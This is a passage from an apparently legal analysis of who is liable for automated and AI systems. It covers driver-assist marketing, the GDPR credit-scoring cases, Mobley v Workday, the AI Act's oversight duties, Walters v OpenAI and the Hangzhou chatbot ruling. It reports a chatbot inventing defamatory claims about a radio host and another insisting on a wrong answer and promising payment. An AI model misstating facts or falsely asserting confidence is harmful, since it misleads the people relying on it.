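Regulators can settle some questions about shared control in advance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to comply. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the department announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has challenged the finding in court.

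That proceeding was about advertising rather than the cause of any crash, but a product's name can affect how closely people supervise a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, concluded that "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. At that rate, a company with a million customers would need to plan for tens of thousands who believe this. The link between the name and a driver's supervision is harder to prove in an individual case. McGee said he had understood that Autopilot did not make his car self-driving, and Cummings had no data showing that the name confused users.

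The same agency had addressed fully self-driving cars in 2016, when Google asked how federal safety standards would apply to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied that it would treat the software as the "driver", because no passenger could drive the car. The answer was about equipment standards that mention a driver, such as those for mirrors and brakes. It did not make the software legally responsible for accidents or determine which company would pay. The agency's reasoning does not extend to a Level 2 car, whose human driver can steer and brake.

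Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring every car that the government authorises as self-driving to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car asks that person to take over, the immunity lasts until the end of a transition period, which must be long enough for a safe handover. The person still has other duties, such as insuring the car. Under an earlier act of 2018, the insurer must pay people injured by a self-driving car and can recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove how the driver and the software shared control.

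The government plans to bring the 2024 act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the arrangement is largely untested. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. A car with a Level 2 system like McGee's would not qualify, and a driver in Britain who looked down for a phone while using such a system would still be legally responsible for driving the car.

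## When an automated output counts as a decision

A loan officer or recruiter usually has time to review a computer's recommendation, but may have no way of checking it. If the recommendation is wrong, the company that supplied the software will say that the lender or employer made the decision. This matters because some laws apply only to decisions, or only to whoever makes them.

Software produces an input to a decision if someone weighs its output with other information and can reach a different result. It makes the decision if the result follows from the output unless someone steps in. Suppose two banks buy the same credit score. Staff at the first bank also look at payslips and savings, and they lend to 300 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score. Staff at the second lend to only five of every 1,000. The score is an input at the first bank but in practice determines the outcome at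 the second, even though the software is the same and a person signs every decision letter at both.

### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered these scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

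Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a person's credit score, the calculation was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automated. The effect on OQ, the loan applicant, was significant because, as the German court that referred the case had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

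The court's best argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA could then avoid the rule by leaving the last step to someone else.

The judgment does not make every score a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU did not say how much a score must influence a lender to count as a decision. On its reasoning, the score is a decision at the second bank in the example and probably not at the first, so a credit agency's legal position depends partly on how its customers use its scores. The agency does not control how they use them, though it could ask.

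Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid authorisation. The CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 binds courts throughout the EU, but the CJEU did not award OQ anything.

### What the company must explain

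The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

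The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. An expert advising the Austrian court had thought she needed the mathematical formula, among other things. The CJEU replied that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself. It suggested that the agency might comply by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

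The agency could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. It can find this out by changing that entry and running the calculation again, even if it uses a trained model whose weights nobody can interpret. The court said that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, and this method makes that demand realistic. But the method can mislead, because several changes might each have reversed the result. A company could mention how long she had lived at her address and leave out that a different sex would have had the same effect.

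Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that if a company considers information protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

### Workday as the employers' agent

American discrimination law reaches software suppliers on a different basis, because it covers employers' agents as well as employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and says they all rejected him. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) mentions a rejection email that arrived late at night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging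 discrimination by race, age and disability. His main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Workday argued that it was neither an employer nor an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed because Workday could be an agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that she relied on a 1984 appeals court decision, under which an agent is liable if an employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to the company's software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others.

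She added that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Before the hearing, she had asked the parties who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college. Employers who did not know would have a good defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, and a vendor that was not their agent might escape liability too, leaving a gap similar to the one that worried the CJEU.

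The judge did not extend the rule to all software. According to Seyfarth, she accepted that spreadsheets and email systems are not agents because nobody has delegated responsibility to them. A later order in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), gives the example of an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, and neither would Workday if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen.

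The distinction therefore depends on who supplied the criteria, not on how much of the work is automatic. This test will be hard to apply to Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports a result such as "strong" or "low". The employer writes the posting, but Workday's software determines what counts as a match.

Workday also argued that its system could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Judge Lin replied in the 2025 order that taking part in a decision is broader than automatic rejection, so a "low" score passed to an employer could be enough. This test is less demanding than the one in *SCHUFA*, where the lender has to draw strongly on the score. It makes the vendor easier to sue, but the applicants still have to prove that the software caused a discriminatory disparity.

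In the 2024 order, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She held that it was not enough to allege that Workday was aware of its tools' adverse effects.

### Where the Workday case stands

Courts have so far ruled on Workday's liability only at the pleading stage, and none has found that its software discriminated. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. In March 2026, she held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate impact claims, according to HR Dive (2026). Workday told HR Dive that it had not trained its tools to use or identify characteristics such as race and age. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge refused in July to let the company appeal immediately.

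A June 2026 order strengthened the case against vendors under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in the hiring decisions, whether or not its customers are liable.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for broader class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. Workday also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had enabled a disputed feature, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not.

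That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because employers reject most applicants anyway. If 5 per cent of older applicants got an interview without the software and 3 per cent with it, the software would have cut their chances by two-fifths, yet nearly all of them would report the same experience. Workday makes a better point when it says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

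### The Australian letter that was not a decision

The companies in *SCHUFA* and *Mobley* denied that their software had decided anything, while the tax office in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018) denied that it had made a decision at all. Mr Pintarich owed A$1.17 million and had asked the office to cancel the interest charge and agree to a payment arrangement. An official entered information into a computer-based template, which produced a letter, according to Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*. The letter, sent in December 2014, said that the office would accept a lump sum by a certain date. Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions* reports that his bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office then said that it had not yet considered his request to cancel the interest.

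Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The trial judge had found that the official had not deliberated about the interest when the letter went out, and HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a decision is not a decision* notes that nobody challenged this finding on appeal. The letter the tax office sent therefore did not express a decision by the office.

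Justice Kerr dissented. He warned that Australian government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that the legal meaning of "decision" had to reflect this. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown an apparent decision by pointing to what they had or had not been thinking.

The majority's rule has some merit in a case about a clerical mistake, since an official who has not considered a request should not normally give away public money. It works badly when no official considers individual cases. If a computer stops someone's disability benefit, and this is not a decision because nobody thought about it, the recipient might have nothing to challenge under a law that lets courts review only decisions. Alternatively, the recipient could argue that the benefit never legally stopped. Some Australian statutes avoid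 the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible minister's or official's own.

A court could also look for the mental process at an earlier stage, as the majority in *Quoine* did when it examined what the programmer had known. That would work for a benefits program that applies an income limit set by an official, but not for a trained model whose rule nobody chose. Kerr's approach covers both kinds of system, but it would sometimes hold the government to a mistake.

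### Autonomy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". The Act's preamble explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree and does not require the system to be unpredictable. The preamble excludes from the definition software that only carries out rules defined by people, which is close to how Judge Lin treated the spreadsheet.

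Systems that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness are generally high-risk under the Act. The Act makes an exception for some systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a company that ranks applicants by predicted performance can't avoid the high-risk classification by calling its ranking preparatory.

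Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act has no rule on who must compensate someone harmed by a wrong decision.

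These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products, they backed 2 August 2028.

### Whether a reviewer takes over the responsibility

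Suppose a recruiter has two hours to review 400 applications that software has already scored, or 18 seconds for each. The recruiter can override any score but agrees with nearly all of them. That agreement alone is little evidence of how carefully the recruiter reviewed the applications. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about as often as one who approves everything without looking.

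The retailer could better test the review by adding 50 strong applications with falsely low scores and counting how many of these errors the recruiter catches. If the recruiter catches only three, or 6 per cent, the software is in effect deciding, whereas catching 40 would show that the recruiter contributes meaningfully to the decisions.

A review that catches 6 per cent should not move responsibility away from the retailer, which employs the recruiter and chose the 18 seconds. Blaming the recruiter personally would create another moral crumple zone. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions also doesn't stop applying just because a person clicks a button. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

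The vendor has more to gain from a person's involvement, but only if that person actually reviews the scores. With 40 rescues out of 50, the vendor could fairly say that its score was an input and that *SCHUFA* did not apply. It might still have taken part in the decision under the test in *Mobley*, though the applicants would find it harder to prove that the score had cost them a job. A recruiter who ignored clear evidence that a score was wrong would also deserve some of the blame.

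A human reviewer may have the time and authority to depart from an automated score but lack the information to check it. The CJEU noted in *SCHUFA* that banks generally do not know how a credit agency arrived at a score. A loan officer could spend an hour on an application, read every payslip and still have no way of discovering that the agency had confused the applicant with someone else who had an unpaid debt.

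## Reasonable care when errors cannot be eliminated

Nobody knows how to build an error-free chatbot with current language models, and a company sued over a chatbot's mistake will often argue this. But a developer may still be able to halve the error rate even if it cannot eliminate errors.

In the hypothetical pharmacy case, a chatbot wrongly told a customer on warfarin that she could take ibuprofen. Under a fault rule, she loses if the pharmacy chain took reasonable measures to prevent such answers. Under a design-defect rule, she wins if a safer version was available and would have protected her. If liability does not depend on care, the chain's efforts are no defence, though she may still have to prove that the chatbot was defective.

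### *Walters* and the missing standard

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the chatbot accurately summarised the excerpts he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it invented a summary accusing the radio host Mark Walters of financial misconduct. The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

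On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) lists the judge's three independent reasons. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not proved fault, and that he had no recoverable damages. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

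Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the judge assessed fault by asking what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience typical of the profession would have done. Walters offered no evidence of the procedures such a publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make things up. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reply that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Under that standard, a developer would be liable for every mistaken output, however much care it had taken.

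The reply is sound, since every newspaper also knows that it will print some errors, but it answers only the broadest possible accusation. Walters could have argued that software unable to open a link should decline to summarise the linked document. An outside brief from a group called TLPC had recommended this kind of argument. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* quotes the brief's suggestion that the court ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the output.

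Besides the gap in the evidence, the judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, citing its efforts to reduce errors and its repeated warnings. OpenAI's expert testified that those efforts were industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not.

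Under American negligence law, a court can find that an industry's usual practice falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug operators had not adopted radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to take a precaution. A better-prepared claimant could call an expert to testify that the leading AI companies have also been too slow.

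*Walters* is a trial court decision and does not bind other courts. The claim would have failed even without the finding of reasonable care, because either of the other two reasons was enough.

### What a warning can achieve

OpenAI's warnings made it unreasonable for Riehl to read the output as fact, and they helped show that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. But Riehl was an unusually wary reader. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", and that the lawsuit was more recent than the information the model had. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight once people trust chatbots more and check them less.

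A general warning also does little to help readers decide which answers to check. If a chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong and the same notice appears under all fifty, a reader has to check them all to find the mistake. Most people will stop checking, much as drivers stop watching the road when Autopilot is working well. A warning that appears only beside answers about combining medicines is more useful, because the reader can call a pharmacist about that one question.

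### The Hangzhou ruling

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in China but gave much fuller guidance on what reasonable care requires. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college, and it gave him inaccurate information about a campus. When he objected, it said that it was right and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the college's admissions information, it said that it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

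The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed, so the ruling is final. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025. The court announced the result on its official account that month but had not published the judgment by February 2026.

The user's best chance of winning was under product liability, which in China does not require fault. The court held that the chatbot was a service rather than a product, and applied ordinary fault liability. The *People's Court Daily*, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court, reported four reasons for this. The chatbot had no specific purpose and no workable standard for quality inspection. The information it generated was not normally highly dangerous. The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control that information. Strict liability might also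 burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The point about control applies to individual answers but not to the error rate, which developers can measure and which the court itself required them to reduce. The concern about the industry reflects a policy choice, as the court acknowledged.

The court described three duties:

- The provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits.
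- It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be inaccurate, with an immediate warning where a user's major interests are at stake.
- It must use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more reliable. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and supplies them to the model before it answers.

CTILS adds that the court expected more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

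Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment printed with the *People's Court Daily* report that the duty about prohibited content is a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault if the chatbot produces such content. The duty about accuracy concerns only the provider's efforts. This difference is defensible even though a provider can predict a prohibited sentence no better than an inaccurate one. A provider can block doubtful answers on a few prohibited subjects and lose some harmless ones, but almost any answer may contain a factual error, so preventing errors the same way would mean answering hardly anything.

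The provider had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used retrieval-augmented generation. The court found that these measures were enough. The user had no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money, and the court found that the wrong answer had not materially affected his decision.

*Walters* and the Hangzhou ruling both define reasonable care in cases where nobody proved harm. A court may require more care when a wrong answer has seriously harmed someone. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, expects Chinese courts to require more of providers that have more control and earn more from the service. She cites the Ultraman cases, in which courts held platforms liable for letting users train models that produced lookalikes of a television superhero.

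### Why the chatbot's promise did not bind

The user also relied on the chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan. Under Chinese law, the offer could bind the company only if it counted as the company's declaration of intent. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make such a declaration or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate an intention to pay, or indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Social and commercial custom did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.

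Air Canada and the German beauty clinic were held responsible for their chatbots' misstatements of fact, whereas the Hangzhou user wanted to enforce a chatbot's promise.

Of the Hangzhou court's reasons, only the one about legal personality applies to every chatbot. Suppose a retailer lets its chatbot approve refunds of up to €50, and the chatbot tells a customer that she will get €30 back. The retailer has used the chatbot to communicate its decisions, and the customer has good reason to believe it, so the court's other reasons would not help the retailer.

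### Two tests for a defective design

American claimants can sometimes avoid the question of carelessness by suing under product liability law. The judge in *Garcia* let such claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of George Mason University lecture slides, notes that some people would call this body of law "highly punitive". Courts use two main tests for defective design, and which one applies depends on the state.

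Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The test works well for a kettle that gives its owner an electric shock, but badly when consumers have no clear idea how safe a product should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver's ankles broke when a wheel collapsed into the floor of her car in a collision. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could not know from ordinary experience how that part of a car should perform in such a crash.

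Most users know that a chatbot may get a campus address wrong, so that error probably falls within their expectations. But few parents would expect a homework assistant to encourage a child's self-harm, and a jury would not need an engineer's testimony to reach that conclusion.

The risk-utility test asks whether a design's dangers outweigh its benefits, considering what a safer design would cost and what users would lose. The 1998 Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. California law is more favorable to claimants, who can succeed under either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test after *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the risk-utility test, once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting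 the burden of proof helps claimants most when the developer has all the test results. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's highest court declined to require claimants to prove an alternative design.

Developers may also turn to a comment in the 1965 Restatement on products that nobody can make completely safe. Its example was the rabies vaccine, which could do serious damage but was worth using because the disease kills. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Courts have applied the comment mainly to medicines and vaccines, whose benefits are large and well documented. A diagnostic tool that saves more patients than it harms fits the comment much better than a companion app for teenagers does. The tool's developer would still have to show that the particular danger was unavoidable, not just that some errors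 were.

### Alternative designs for a trained model

Some invented figures for the pharmacy's chatbot illustrate the risk-utility test. The chatbot answers 1 million questions a year about combining medicines and gets 5,000 wrong. Ten customers a year suffer injuries costing an average of $50,000 each, or $500,000 in total.

| Alternative design | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
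| A filter that stops 70 per cent of the dangerous answers | $120,000, half of it for inconvenience to customers whose correct answers it blocks | $350,000 | Yes |
| A pharmacist who answers every such question | $4 million | $500,000 | No |
| The filter, plus a pharmacist for the 20,000 questions about blood thinners | $80,000 more than the filter alone | $100,000 more, if two of the three remaining injuries involve blood thinners | Yes |

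If the chain had installed only the filter, it could truthfully say that its chatbot still made unavoidable errors and that it could not afford a pharmacist for every question. But the customer on warfarin would have a good case, because the narrower precaution was worth its cost and would have protected her. Real figures will be far less certain, and a jury may dislike hearing a company put a price on injuries, but a claimant clearly gains by proposing a specific change.

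A filter is the easiest alternative to prove because an expert can run old conversations through it and count how many dangerous answers and how many good ones it blocks.

A claimant will find it harder to prove that the developer should have trained the model differently. She probably cannot afford to train another large model, so her expert may have to compare the chatbot with a competitor's, which will differ in many ways besides the training method. Fine-tuning is cheaper, so an expert might train a copy of the model to decline questions it often gets wrong and then measure the result. The expert would need access to the model, which the developer will resist giving. The developer can also object that a model that declines too often is less useful.

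Age limits restrict who uses a model without changing the model. They make most sense when the danger is mainly to children, but no age check is perfect. In 2023 OpenAI chose the company Yoti to check the ages of its Italian users, partly by estimating them from selfies. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision of Italy's data protection authority, the estimates had an average error of 1.79 years. A check set at 13 would therefore let many 12-year-olds through. A company could instead require an estimated age of 16 and ask anyone below it for an identity document. This would be safer, but it could exclude 14-year-olds without one.

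Delaying the release is the most doubtful alternative, because it does not describe a different product. A claimant who argues that the developer should have waited until the model made no mistakes is repeating the argument that failed in *Walters*. She has a better case if she can point to a particular test that would have taken, say, three weeks, revealed the danger and led to a repair, because the burden and benefit of the delay are then known.

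### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The injured person still has to prove a defect, as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains.

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, so a developer cannot rely on the distinction between services and products that helped the Hangzhou provider. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result. A company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its own name on it is also liable as the manufacturer. This could include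 the pharmacy chain if it gave its rented chatbot its own brand.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already held this in *Krone* (2021), about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's medical advice is information too, like the column. The customer would reply that her complaint is about the software that generated the advice. Her reply is better because the directive expressly covers AI systems, many of which only generate text and images, but no court has decided the point.

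A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so it resembles the American consumer-expectation test. Warnings count for less than they did in *Walters*. Under the preamble, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children.

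Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Proving that nobody specified the behaviour therefore does little to protect a developer from liability.

A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains responsible for the product's safety, although the directive does not oblige it to supply any. If the owner fails to install an update, a court may reduce the manufacturer's liability. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the preamble treats it as a new product from that moment, which starts a new ten-year period for bringing claims.

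The directive would have changed the result in *Benavides* had it applied. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party was also at fault. The driver was a third party to the bystanders, so Tesla would have owed them their full losses of $129 million instead of one third of that amount, and could then have tried to recover some of the money from the driver.

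### Proving a defect in an opaque system

Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what OpenAI should have done. The European Union directive makes evidence easier to get and reduces how much an injured person needs. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply with the order, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

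A further presumption is designed for complex technology. If a defect, or its causal link to the damage, remains excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant need only show that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

These rules would help the customer on warfarin, but none of the claimants in *Walters*, *Moffatt* or the Hangzhou case could have used them, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, and allowed them to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025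 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses the existing directive does not cover still depend mainly on each country's ordinary rules.

### Known errors and undiscoverable defects

The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The manufacturer must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. If the manufacturer still controls the product through updates after the sale, knowledge that becomes accessible during that time also counts. A developer may therefore lose the defence if researchers publish the problem while the developer is still updating the model.

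Developers have known for years that language models produce false statements, and they warn about it. The defence for undiscoverable defects is therefore a poor fit for an ordinary hallucination, even if no existing method could have prevented it.

An English court decided a closely parallel case, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the earlier 1985 directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. He also held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the infection was avoidable. Later English judges have disagreed with him on the second point and been willing to consider whether a safer product was possible.

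A developer would do better to argue that there was no defect. The public is hardly entitled to expect a chatbot that is always right, even if it may be entitled to expect clean blood. A court will have to decide how safe the answers should be for the use in question, since an error rate acceptable for film recommendations may be far too high for advice on drug combinations. Comparing the chatbot with competing products and with a pharmacist would help, so some of the evidence will closely resemble the evidence in a negligence case.

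Member states may also keep or introduce rules that remove the defence, though new rules must be limited to specific kinds of product and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence under the old directive.

### Italy's case over inaccurate outputs

Data protection law offers another way to deal with errors that a developer cannot fully prevent. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, citing among other concerns that some of the chatbot's information about people was inaccurate.

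The authority lifted the restriction in April on several conditions. One required OpenAI to provide a tool through which people in Italy could have inaccurate data about them corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, deleted. This condition allowed for the limits of the technology but still required OpenAI to act on errors it could not correct.

OpenAI's answers suggest that this was at least partly feasible. It told the authority that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and that when correction was not enough, it excluded the personal information from the chatbot's output. The German beauty clinic similarly suppressed a word that its chatbot had misused. Suppression is crude because it also removes true statements, but a developer that cannot correct an answer may still be able to block it.

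In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Inaccurate outputs had helped to start the investigation, but the later judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), does not list them among the breaches. The listed breaches concerned an unreported data leak, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered.

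The Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, the regulator where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cases that affect several countries. The Irish regulator took on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then, but the court held that the authority should have transferred the case to Ireland. The court did not decide OpenAI's other nine objections, so it did not clear the company or establish what accuracy the GDPR requires of a chatbot.

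The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the intervention worked anyway, because within weeks OpenAI had introduced age verification, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. The claim about age verification is overstated, because in April 2023 OpenAI only asked new users for their date of birth. It did not choose Yoti to verify ages until September.

### Which standard follows from which characterization

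The rulings differ in what the claimant wanted and in how the court described the AI system, so each entry below describes only a tendency. The results are strictest when a court finds control, and claims of autonomy have rarely lowered the standard.

| How the court described the system or the harm | Standard that followed | Ruling | Level and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable: the defendants allegedly knew of the general danger before release | A duty to take reasonable care | *Garcia* | US federal trial court, pleading stage; settled |
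| Foreseeable: some errors were certain, but the claimant proved no missing precaution | No liability in negligence | *Walters* | US state trial court, summary judgment |
| Controllable: the company could configure, correct and switch off its chatbot | Responsibility for the chatbot's statements without proof of fault, for an injunction | Hamm | German regional appeal court; not final in June 2026 |
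| Controllable: driver and manufacturer could each have prevented the crash | Each is liable for its share of the fault | *Benavides* | US federal jury verdict; appeal pending in August 2026 |
| Not fully controllable: the provider could not determine each answer | Fault liability, with duties to warn and to use industry-standard measures | Hangzhou | Chinese first-instance court; final |
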